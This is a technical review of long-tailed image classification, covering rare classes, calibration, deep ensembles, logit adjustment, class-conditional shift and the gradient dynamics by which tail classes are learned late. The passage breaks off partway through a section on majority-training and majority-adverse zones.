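# Rare classes in long-tailed training: why they are under-fitted, and whether ensembles give them calibrated predictions

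## Long-tailed data, calibration and model averaging

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Real data seldom contain the same number of examples of every class. Training data are long-tailed when a few classes have many examples and a large number of classes have few. Wildlife photographs are a typical case, because some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, 2017). *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of disease detection, where healthy people form the large class, patients form the small one, and mistaking a patient for a healthy person is the more serious error.

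A class with many training examples is a head class, and a class with few is a tail class. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) call data long-tailed only if it has very many small classes whose combined number of examples is significant. By this definition, a fraud-detection dataset with two unequal classes is imbalanced but not long-tailed.

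Networks trained in the standard way on long-tailed data tend to misclassify tail classes with high confidence. One proposed remedy is to average the predictions of several networks. Whether this works depends on what the test measures and what the average represents.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments begin with a balanced data set and throw images away. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, did this to CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. They shrank the training classes along an exponential curve and left the test set alone. The result is CIFAR-100-LT, the workhorse of the field. With the classes sorted from largest to smallest, K classes in all and an imbalance ratio of ρ, class k keeps

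nₖ = n₁ · μ^(k−1) images, where μ = ρ^(−1/(K−1)).

At a ratio of 100, μ is about 0.955, so each class is about 4.5 per cent smaller than the one before it, and the classes run from 500 images down to 5. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, reports a total of 10,847 images and a median class size of 50. By the formula, the 31 classes with 20 images or fewer hold about 325 images, or 3 per cent of the training set, but they make up 31 per cent of the test set. A network can therefore do very well on the training distribution while ignoring classes that make up nearly a third of the test set.

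Most papers also use two larger benchmarks, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet, which is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. iNaturalist 2018 is naturally imbalanced because people photograph some species more often than others.

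| Data set | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | 100 | 10,847 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | about 115,800 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 3 |

The class range for iNaturalist comes from *LIFT+* (2025). The test sizes in the last column come from *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) for ImageNet-LT and *Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (2020) for iNaturalist, where the validation images serve as the test set. With only three test images per class, accuracy on a single iNaturalist species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so any statement about rare species has to rest on results pooled over thousands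 of them.

All three test sets are balanced, so overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. Balancing test sets is a convention, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the data in deployment may well be long-tailed too.

Overall accuracy can hide very low accuracy on tail classes, so papers also report accuracy by group. Liu and colleagues set the usual boundaries: many-shot classes have more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still groups classes this way, reporting results for head, medium and tail subsets on the same benchmarks. But the boundaries vary between papers. Yuan counts a class with exactly 20 images as tail. In LVIS, a benchmark for finding and outlining objects in images, a class is rare only if it has fewer than 11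 examples. Li and Zhang split the classes into equal thirds regardless of image counts, so the tail of CIFAR-100-LT is the last 34 classes.

The definition of the tail hardly matters on CIFAR-100-LT, since the largest of the last 34 classes has about 23 images, but it matters a lot on ImageNet-LT. Li and Zhang report a tail accuracy of 52 per cent for their own method and 32 per cent for a rival, but according to a footnote, the rival's tail classes contained fewer images. The overall accuracies of the two methods were less than four points apart. The mildest version of CIFAR-100-LT, with an imbalance ratio of 10, has no few-shot classes, because its smallest class still has 49 images.

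### Scores, probabilities and the training loss

For each input a network computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

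Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, so at an imbalance ratio of 100 the largest class counts a hundred times as heavily as the smallest.

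Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, a small 32-layer image network, with this ordinary recipe. Its test error was 29 per cent on balanced CIFAR-100 and 62 per cent at an imbalance ratio of 100. Part of that gap comes from having less data, since the imbalanced training set has nearly four fifths fewer images, but the errors are concentrated in the tail. In Yuan's runs with the same architecture, averaged over three random seeds, test accuracy at a ratio of 100 was 66.7 per cent on head classes, 38.4 on medium classes and 10.8 on tail classes.

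### Failing on the training images, or only on new ones

A tail accuracy of 10.8 per cent on test images does not show whether the network under-fitted or over-fitted the rare classes. If it under-fitted, it still misclassifies the rare training images when training stops. If it over-fitted, it classifies a class's five training images correctly but fails on new ones because it has not learned what the five have in common. In both cases, the network has not learned the class's pattern. Longer training or heavier weights on rare classes might fix under-fitting but would do little for over-fitting.

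Yuan's runs suggest that the network fits the tail training images but does not generalise from them. Training loss ended near zero under every sampling scheme in the study, while tail accuracy on test images never rose above 13.5 per cent at an imbalance ratio of 100. Under ordinary sampling, a near-zero average loss is weak evidence that the network fitted the tail, because tail images make up only 3 per cent of that average. The run with class-balanced sampling, in which Yuan drew every class equally often, is better evidence because tail images made up about 31 per cent of what the network trained on. If Yuan computed the loss on the images as drawn, which is the usual practice, a value near zero means that the network had fitted the tail images too. Tail accuracy on the test set was still only 9.2 per cent, slightly worse than with no balancing. Yuan interprets this as the network memorising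 the few tail examples it had.

This result comes from one small network on one data set, and Yuan did not report training accuracy by class, but it is enough to justify keeping the distinction.

### Calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is about whether the stated confidence can be taken at face value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with an example: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

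P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can check this for every value of p, so the usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the two quantities bin by bin. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With n predictions sorted into M bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

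| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.11, which papers usually write as 11 per cent. The network is over-confident here, with an average confidence of 74 per cent and an accuracy of 63 per cent. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a network that was under-confident by the same amounts would get the same score. ECE also changes with the number of bins, as *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

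A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01 on every image, its ECE on a balanced test set is zero, but its accuracy is only 1 per cent. Models that are accurate but poorly calibrated are more common. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer residual network was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a 5-layer network of an older design, but much worse calibrated, with average confidence well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which a network can reduce only by raising its confidence once it classifies almost all its training images correctly. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Both findings come from benchmarks with roughly equal class sizes.

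With long-tailed training, the ECE of the whole test set is an average over classes that behave very differently. Taking the largest softmax probability as the confidence, Li and Zhang found an ECE of 11.5 per cent on head classes and 36.8 per cent on tail classes, against 19.4 per cent overall. The overall ECE was therefore only about half the ECE on tail classes.

### The posterior and the averaged prediction

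Ordinary training returns one setting of the network's parameters, usually written θ. A Bayesian treatment returns a probability distribution over all possible settings. It starts from a prior p(θ), which says how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the setting gives to the training labels. The result, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior:

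p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

where D is the training set and the product runs over its images xᵢ and labels yᵢ. The product is the exponential of minus the summed cross-entropy loss. So two networks with the same total training loss have the same support from the data, and only the prior can separate them. The usual prior, a bell curve centred on zero, mildly favours networks with small weights.

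To predict the label y of a new image x, the Bayesian recipe takes the prediction of every possible network and weights each by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

If only two settings were possible, with posterior weights 0.7 and 0.3, and they gave a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the averaged prediction would be 0.69. If the data allow only one setting, the posterior puts all its weight there, and averaging gives the same prediction as that single network. Averaging therefore makes a difference only where plausible networks disagree. A head class with 500 images contributes 500 factors to the product above and a tail class with five images contributes five, so one would expect the data to constrain the network's behaviour much more tightly on the head class.

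Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. Even ResNet-32 has about 470,000 parameters. The cheap substitute is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed for this purpose in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). One trains M networks of the same design separately, each from its own random starting point and with the training images in its own random order, and then averages their probabilities:

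p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ).

By default, they trained five networks, each on all the data. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the training set, a classic way to make ensemble members differ, but this made the results worse. They explain that a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. For a tail class with five images, that would leave about three distinct images.

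A deep ensemble is a crude approximation to the posterior. It represents a distribution over hundreds of thousands of dimensions with five points, weights them equally whatever their posterior probability, and does nothing to ensure that training finds networks in proportion to that probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to Bayesian networks, not as a posterior. They noted that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and converges on it as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models and can outperform every member even when none of them is true. So if an ensemble improves predictions for rare classes, that does not by itself show that the problem was uncertainty about the parameters.

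### The claim about rare classes

Other researchers had already applied ensembles to long-tailed data with some success, and Li and Zhang offer a Bayesian explanation of why ensembles work there. For tail classes, they write, "there is not enough evidence to support a single solution". Many solutions then fit the training data equally well and give complementary predictions, so a method that keeps only one solution loses the others. Li and Zhang conclude that estimating the full posterior is essential. Their training method treats the members of an ensemble as "particles", a handful of points that together represent the posterior, and adds a term that pushes the particles apart.

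The argument is intuitive and fits the arithmetic of five factors against 500, but Li and Zhang give it in only a few sentences, to motivate a method. Their experiments compare methods on accuracy, calibration and serious mistakes. They do not measure how many equally good solutions exist, or whether those solutions disagree more about rare classes than about common ones. The premise that scarce data leave the tail undetermined in this way therefore still needs checking. If separately trained networks mostly make the same mistakes on the tail, averaging them will help little.

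Even if networks disagree about a rare class, averaging them may not raise accuracy on it. Their predictions can still be biased, on average, towards a head class that resembles the rare one, and averaging keeps that bias.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. An ensemble could give calibrated probabilities for rare classes while still misclassifying most of their examples, or it could classify more of them correctly and be miscalibrated. Averaging networks that disagree lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the single networks were over-confident and worsens it if they were not.

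## How training and test data differ for rare classes

The bias towards head classes, which averaging would keep, has two sources in the data. The probability of an image x with label y is p(y) · p(x | y), where p(y) is the frequency of the class and p(x | y) describes what its images look like. Training data can differ from test data in either factor. Under label shift, only the class frequencies differ. Under class-conditional shift, a class's training images do not represent its test images. Long-tailed benchmarks have label shift by design, and it is simple to correct. Class-conditional shift comes from having too few images and is much harder to correct.

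### Label shift and logit adjustment

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class once the image is known. For the training data it reads

p_train(y | x) = p(x | y) · p_train(y) / p_train(x),

and for the test data it reads the same with the test frequencies in place of the training ones. Under label shift the factor p(x | y) is common to both equations, so dividing one by the other removes it:

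p_test(y | x) ∝ p_train(y | x) · p_test(y) / p_train(y).

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one over the classes. The terms p_train(x) and p_test(x) are the same for every class, so they cancel in the rescaling.

Cross-entropy training pushes a network towards predicting p_train(y | x). A network that has learned this distribution perfectly is right to prefer the common class when an image could belong to either a common or a rare class, because most such images in the training data belong to the common class. On a balanced test set, the same preference produces errors.

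Suppose a head class has 500 training images and a tail class has 5, and the network gives a new image a probability of 0.8 for the head class and 0.2 for the tail class. Correcting for a balanced test set means dividing each probability by its class's training count, then rescaling so that they sum to 1. The division gives 0.8/500 = 0.0016 and 0.2/5 = 0.04, which rescale to 0.04 and 0.96, so the prediction changes from the head class to the tail class. With these counts, the tail class is predicted whenever its original probability exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

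Dividing a probability by a frequency is the same as subtracting the logarithm of the frequency from the logit, hence the name logit adjustment. In the example the tail class gains ln(100), about 4.6, on the head class. The idea is old, and Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, worked out two ways of using it with neural networks. One can train as usual and then predict the class with the largest value of

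zₖ − τ · log πₖ,

where πₖ is the share of class k in the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction (the derivation gives τ = 1). Or one can add τ · log πₖ to the logits inside the softmax during training and leave it out at test time. The network's own logits then have to carry the balanced prediction, because the added term already accounts for the frequencies. With τ = 1 this second version is the widely used balanced softmax.

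The training version requires a larger logit lead for rare classes. Suppose there are two classes, and a tail image's logit for its correct class is 1 above its logit for the head class. Under the ordinary softmax, the correct class gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the adjustment, if the head class is 100 times as common, the probability during training is only 0.03 and the loss is 3.6, so training keeps widening the gap.

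An older remedy multiplies each image's loss by the inverse of its class frequency. Menon and colleagues note that this does little for a network that can fit every training image, because a solution with zero loss stays optimal however the losses are weighted. Another remedy rescales the final layer's weights, which have been observed to be larger for head classes. Menon and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. When they used Adam, the weights were either smaller for head classes or unrelated in size to class frequency.

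### What the correction guarantees

The balanced error is the average of the error rates of the individual classes:

(1/K) Σₖ P(prediction is wrong | y = k).

Balanced error is lowest when the classifier picks the class under which the image is most likely, i.e. the class with the largest p(x | y). This rule does not use the class frequencies.

A training loss is consistent for the balanced error if the model that minimises its expected value also has the lowest possible balanced error. Menon and colleagues prove this for logit adjustment with τ = 1. They also show that some earlier losses, which give each rare class a fixed extra margin, are not consistent even with two classes. But the proof is about the expected loss, so in effect it assumes unlimited data from every class.

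Consistency also concerns the predicted class, not its probability. The adjusted probabilities are calibrated only if the original ones were and the test frequencies are the ones assumed. If 20 per cent of the long-tailed images with the output (0.8, 0.2) belong to the tail class, then 96 per cent of the balanced test images with that output do. The adjustment can magnify an error in the original probabilities. For example, the network might give a tail class a probability of 0.02 where the true share is 0.002. The usual ECE hardly reflects this error of under two percentage points, because it measures only the confidence in the predicted class. After the adjustment, however, the predicted probability is 0.67 and the true share is 0.17.

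Neural networks are often miscalibrated, so Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating first, or choosing τ by how well calibrated the results are on held-out data. Adjusting with a τ other than 1 gives the same predictions as dividing all the logits by τ and then adjusting with τ = 1. Dividing by a τ above 1 makes the network less confident.

The test frequencies are often unknown. *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wei, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that precise estimates of them could reduce the error substantially. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) shows how a wrong assumption about them lowers accuracy, using ImageNet-LT test sets with different class distributions. Balanced softmax reached 62.5 per cent accuracy on a test set imbalanced 50 to 1 in the same direction as the training data, but only 39.7 per cent when the order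 was reversed, so that the training tail was common at test time. The paper's own method, which uses the test frequencies in its correction, scored 67.6 and 51.1 per cent. It led by only 2.4 points on the uniform test set, so most of its 11-point lead on the reversed one probably comes from using the right frequencies.

### The prior a trained network has absorbed

Dividing by the class frequencies is exactly right only if the network has learned p_train(y | x). One can test this by averaging the probabilities the network gives each class over the whole training set. If the network had learned the training distribution exactly, each class's average would equal its share of the images. Bhat and colleagues call the actual average the effective prior, and they found that on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200, it favoured head classes more than the class counts did.

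Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, measured how far a class's mean predicted probability is from its share of the training images in networks trained with the ordinary softmax. The table gives the average difference, in per cent. Their tail is the last 30 classes on CIFAR-100-LT and the classes with fewer than 20 images on ImageNet-LT.

| Training set | Head | Medium | Tail |
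|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 10 | +6.4 | −5.3 | −29.4 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 50 | +4.8 | −12.5 | −58.9 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | +3.8 | −17.7 | −71.6 |
| ImageNet-LT | +0.5 | −1.5 | −12.9 |

The 72 per cent shortfall for the tail at a ratio of 100 means that the network under-fitted the tail training images. A class's total includes the probability it receives on its own images, so the network must have given the correct label of those images less than 29 per cent probability on average. This does not contradict Yuan's evidence that the network fitted the tail images, because that evidence came from class-balanced rather than ordinary sampling.

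Zhu and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between training and test data is not the root cause of the trouble with rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, their ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, misclassified a larger share of the tail's training images than of the head's, a result that does not depend on the test set. They also found a particularly large disparity between head and tail on a data set of objects cropped from LVIS, even though its test set is also heavily imbalanced. This is a fair objection to treating label shift as the full explanation. The derivation still holds, however, because it starts from p_train(y | x), and they found that the network falls short of that distribution.

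Both groups changed the correction accordingly. Bhat and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the effective prior instead of the class frequency. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, a ResNet-32 scored 47.6 per cent with no correction, 52.9 with the frequency correction and 53.4 with the effective prior. At a ratio of 200 the figures were 43.4, 48.7 and 49.6. Most of the gain comes from correcting with the plain class frequencies, and using the effective prior adds less than a point. The uncorrected score is about nine points above what Cui and colleagues got with the same architecture, so the training recipe can matter more than either correction.

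The effective prior helps more when a network has already trained with a frequency-adjusted loss, because some bias remains that cannot be calculated from the class counts. On CIFAR-10-LT, which has ten classes, correcting such a network raised its accuracy from 80.8 to 85.8 per cent at an imbalance ratio of 200. On CIFAR-100-LT, the same correction added at most 0.2 points.

Zhu and colleagues still base the training-time adjustment on class counts but let its strength vary. Their loss adds β · log nₖ to the logit of each class k, where nₖ is the number of training images in that class. This is the loss of Menon and colleagues with τ = β, and it is balanced softmax when β = 1. They argue that β = 1 follows from the true distribution, but that a network trained on finite data may need another value. On most of their data sets, another value gave higher average accuracy. On Places-LT, they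 chose β = 1.3 because it had the highest accuracy on the test images, which gives the tuned version an advantage over a fixed β = 1.

### Five images do not represent a class

Places-LT has 365 scene categories, each with between 5 and 4,980 training images and 100 test images. Zhu and colleagues' results on this dataset show what remains after the frequency correction. Recall is the percentage of a class's images that the network classifies correctly, averaged here over the classes in each group. The tail classes again have fewer than 20 training images each.

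| β | Training recall, head | Training recall, tail | Test recall, head | Test recall, tail | Test recall, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 35.5 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| 1.3 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 34.9 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| 1.6 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

At β = 1.1, the network classified training images from head and tail classes almost equally well, but its test accuracy was 35 per cent on head classes and 20 per cent on tail classes. A stronger adjustment nearly closed this gap, but mostly by raising tail accuracy while lowering head accuracy, and average recall varied by only about a point across adjustment strengths. The network fits the rare training images but generalizes poorly to other images of the same classes.

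Jamal, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective*, had already located the problem in the assumption behind class balancing. They wrote the expected test error as an average over training data in which each example's loss L carries a weight:

test error = E_train[ L · w · (1 + ε) ],

where w = p_test(y) / p_train(y) and ε = p_test(x | y) / p_train(x | y) − 1. The weight w corrects for label shift. The term ε measures how far the class's training images depart from its test images, and class-balancing methods set it to zero. Jamal and colleagues think this reasonable for a class such as dogs, whose many and varied training images cover what the classifier will meet. They think it unreasonable for the king eider, a sea duck with few photographs in iNaturalist.

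Their remedy is to estimate ε for each training image. They first hold out a small balanced development set and train the network in the ordinary way. Then, for each batch of training images, they take a trial step, measure the trial network's loss on the development images, adjust the training images' weights to lower that loss, and take the real step. Across six data sets and three loss functions, this did better than class-balanced weights alone.

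The method's weights can only rescale images that are in the training set. If no training photograph shows the bird in flight, changing ε cannot add one. The development set is drawn from the same few images, so evaluating on it cannot reveal what they lack either.

Even so, the assumption that p_train(x | y) = p_test(x | y) remains standard. Li and Zhang call it "Intra-class Consistency" and use it to reduce the importance weights in their posterior to a ratio of class frequencies. Bhat and colleagues call it "safe", and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still makes it. At the population level, the assumption holds for the CIFAR benchmarks by construction. Cui and colleagues removed training images at random, so the five left in the smallest class are a random sample of that class's original images, whereas a head class keeps 500.

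A network trains on only a sample of each class. *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) distinguishes the observed distribution of a class, which consists of the available samples, from its underlying distribution. The two always differ, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a fifth of all photographs of a species show the juvenile, which looks unlike the adult. The chance that five random photographs include no juvenile is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With 500 photographs, the chance is effectively zero. If a variant makes up 5 per cent of the class, the chance that five photographs include none is 77 per cent. The mean of any image feature also has a standard error ten times as large over five examples as over 500.

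The assumption holds for the distribution that generated the data but not for the data itself. This difference barely matters for a head class, but for a tail class it can matter more than the frequency correction, which assumes the class's appearance is known.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness to Class-Conditional Distribution Shift in Long-Tailed Recognition*, describe this shift as an inevitable result of having few examples. Two common responses are to synthesise new tail images and to transfer variation from head classes to tail classes. Li and colleagues object that both are indirect and that the synthetic examples may themselves be biased. Their own method, distributionally robust augmentation, trains the network to withstand the shift. Robust training minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions close to the observed data, instead of the average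 loss on the data itself, so the network has to do reasonably well on versions of the class that the sample could have missed. They prove a bound on the test error that reflects this benefit, and report that adding their method to existing rebalancing and augmentation methods greatly improves them.

The size of such gains depends on the baseline. Bhat and colleagues list accuracies for an earlier method from the same family, described in *Distributional Robustness Loss for Long-tail Learning* (2021). On ImageNet-LT it scored 53.5 per cent, against 48.6 for ordinary training and 52.3 for balanced softmax. On iNaturalist 2018 it scored 69.7, below balanced softmax's 70.6. The training set-ups may differ, but these figures do not suggest that robustness removes the damage. Robustness only protects against variations close to the training images, and a juvenile that looks nothing like the adult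 may be too different from images of adults to be covered.

The problem remains when training starts from a large pre-trained model. Cheung (2025) studies the fine-tuning of such models and argues that the existing loss ignores the mismatch in p(x | y), so tail classes gain less than head classes even when images and text are better matched. Cheung adds a factor to the loss to compensate for the mismatch.

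### When the missing examples are not missing at random

Random sampling is the favourable case. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, study data in which some rare examples are less likely than others to enter the records at all. Small firms that go bankrupt may vanish from a database, for instance, while small firms that survive stay in it. Let π₁(x) be the chance of recording a rare example with features x, and π₀(x) the same chance for a common one. Then

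observed log-odds = true log-odds + log( π₁(x) / π₀(x) ).

If the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every x, the last term is a constant. This is ordinary label shift, and logit adjustment removes the term. If the ratio varies with x, no single offset per class can remove it.

Suppose 20 per cent of small firms and 10 per cent of large firms go bankrupt, but a database keeps every surviving firm, half of the bankrupt large ones and a tenth of the bankrupt small ones. About 2.4 per cent of the small firms and 5.3 per cent of the large firms in the database are then bankrupt, so large firms wrongly appear more likely to go bankrupt. Restoring the true odds requires multiplying the recorded odds of bankruptcy by ten for small firms and by two for large ones. Multiplying both by the same factor would still leave large firms with the higher odds.

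Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that it is impossible to separate the true probabilities from this distortion using the observed data alone. A held-out test set drawn from the same records does not help, because it has the same gaps. They therefore recommend their approach only where there is an independent reason to suspect selective recording, and do not claim the problem is universal.

Their method is an unusual ensemble because its members train on different data, chosen to counter a specific distortion. It splits the range of features into regions, pairs the common examples from each region with all the rare examples, trains one classifier on each of these sets and combines their predictions. On tabular data in which they had simulated selective recording, it beat the standard imbalance methods on unbiased test sets. The standard methods did better on data with ordinary class imbalance.

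### What the members of an ensemble share

Every member of a standard deep ensemble trains on the same images with the same class counts, so averaging the members does not correct for label shift. In the earlier example with 500 and 5 images, suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the tail class. Their average is 0.2, so the head class still wins, and only dividing by class frequency raises the tail class to 0.96. More members would give a steadier estimate of p_train(y | x), which is the wrong quantity for the test data. Some ensembles do correct for label shift by training experts towards different class balances, but the correction comes from the changed balances.

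Averaging an ensemble's predictions may help under class-conditional shift. If all five training photographs of a species show adults, no member has seen a juvenile. But the members may extrapolate to juveniles differently, and after correction for class frequencies, their average prediction may rank the correct class first. The same holds for averaging over a posterior on the parameters, which is based on the same five images of the species.

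## How gradient training treats rare classes: late learning, then memorisation

When a tail class has only five training images, other classes supply most of the thousands of small parameter updates, so the network usually learns the tail class late, after the head classes. If training continues long enough, the network classifies the five images perfectly but still fails on new ones.

### Why the head classes come first

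Training lowers the loss f by repeated small steps against its gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter. The loss is a sum over images, so one can group its gradient by class:

∇f = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K, where gₖ = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ over the images i of class k.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and n is the number of training images. At the start of training, the network does badly on every class, and an average image produces about the same slope whatever its class, so the length of gₖ is roughly proportional to the size of class k.

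A short gradient by itself would only make the tail slow to learn. But the head's gradient can also make the network worse on the tail, as Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, show for two classes. A step of size η changes the tail's loss by about

−η · |g_tail|² · (1 + C · cos α),

where C = |g_head| / |g_tail| and α is the angle between the two gradients. The tail's loss falls only if cos α is greater than −1/C. With gradients of equal length, any angle short of 180 degrees will do. With C = 60, the limit is about 91 degrees. At 100 degrees, the tail's loss rises more than nine times as fast as it would fall if the network trained on the tail alone. Angles above 90 degrees are easy to come by, because a head image raises the head's logit and lowers the tail's, while a tail image does the opposite.

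Francazi and colleagues trained a network on two classes with an imbalance of 60 to 1, using all the images for every step. Within the first epoch (one pass through the data), recall went to 100 per cent on the common class and to zero on the rare one. They call this the minority initial drop. Ye, Zhan and Chao had already observed in 2021 that networks learn rare classes later, and called the early period the "under-fitting phase of minor classes". It ends when the network classifies the common images well enough that their gradient shrinks to the size of the rare images' gradient. Francazi and colleagues expect the length of this period to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio.

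Rescaling each class's gradient to the same length before adding the gradients together eliminated the drop. After about 200 epochs, the network was better than the ordinary one was at any point in 3,500.

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With batches of 128, one epoch of CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100 has 85 batches, and the smallest class appears in at most five of them. When it does appear, its gradient usually comes from a single image, so the gradient's direction is much noisier than the head's. Francazi and colleagues found that equal gradient lengths no longer prevented the drop with small batches. Filling every batch with equal numbers of images from each class did prevent it in all their experiments. This helps only in the early phase, since Yuan's class-balanced sampling, which is nearly the same method,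 did not raise tail accuracy on test images.

### The pull towards a constant prediction

A network can lower its loss quickly by giving every image the same class probabilities. Under cross-entropy, the best such probabilities are the class frequencies. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, these are 4.6 per cent for the largest class and 0.05 per cent for the smallest, so the network always predicts the largest class.

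Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks pass close to this constant solution early in training. They proved it for deep linear networks (several layers with no non-linear steps between them) with bias terms, which are learned offsets that do not depend on the input. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and a bias term acts like an extra feature that every input has, which strengthens the pattern linking the average input to the average label. They also saw this early phase in convolutional networks, and without bias terms when the inputs resembled one another.

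Their main task used hierarchical labels, some of which applied to more inputs than others, rather than classes with few examples. Applying the result to long-tailed data is therefore an inference, but it fits the minority initial drop well. The constant solution favours no class on balanced data, but on long-tailed data it assigns every input to the largest class, so recall is 100 per cent on that class and zero on the rest.

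After this phase the network learns distinctions between classes, again starting with the common ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183.

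They explain the order with a simplified model that uses no images, only two matrices whose product is fitted to the labels. One matrix represents the classes, and the other has a freely adjustable column for every training example. The labels contain three kinds of distinction (common against common, common against rare, rare against rare), each with a strength σ, and the model learns each one in a time proportional to 1/σ. For an imbalance ratio R, the distinction between common classes is √R times as strong as the one between rare classes. At R = 10 the rare classes should therefore take about 3.2 times as long to learn. In the real network they took about 4.6 times as long, which is reasonable agreement given that the simplified model uses a different loss and training method. At R = 100 the predicted factor is 10.

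### Majority-training and majority-adverse zones

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, describe the delay geometrically. They split the loss into a majority part and a minority part, L = L₁ + L₀, and divide the parameter space into two zones. In the majority-training zone, ∇L · ∇L₁ is positive, so a small gradient step on the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. The rest of the space is the majority-adverse zone, where they prove that the minority's loss cannot rise during training.

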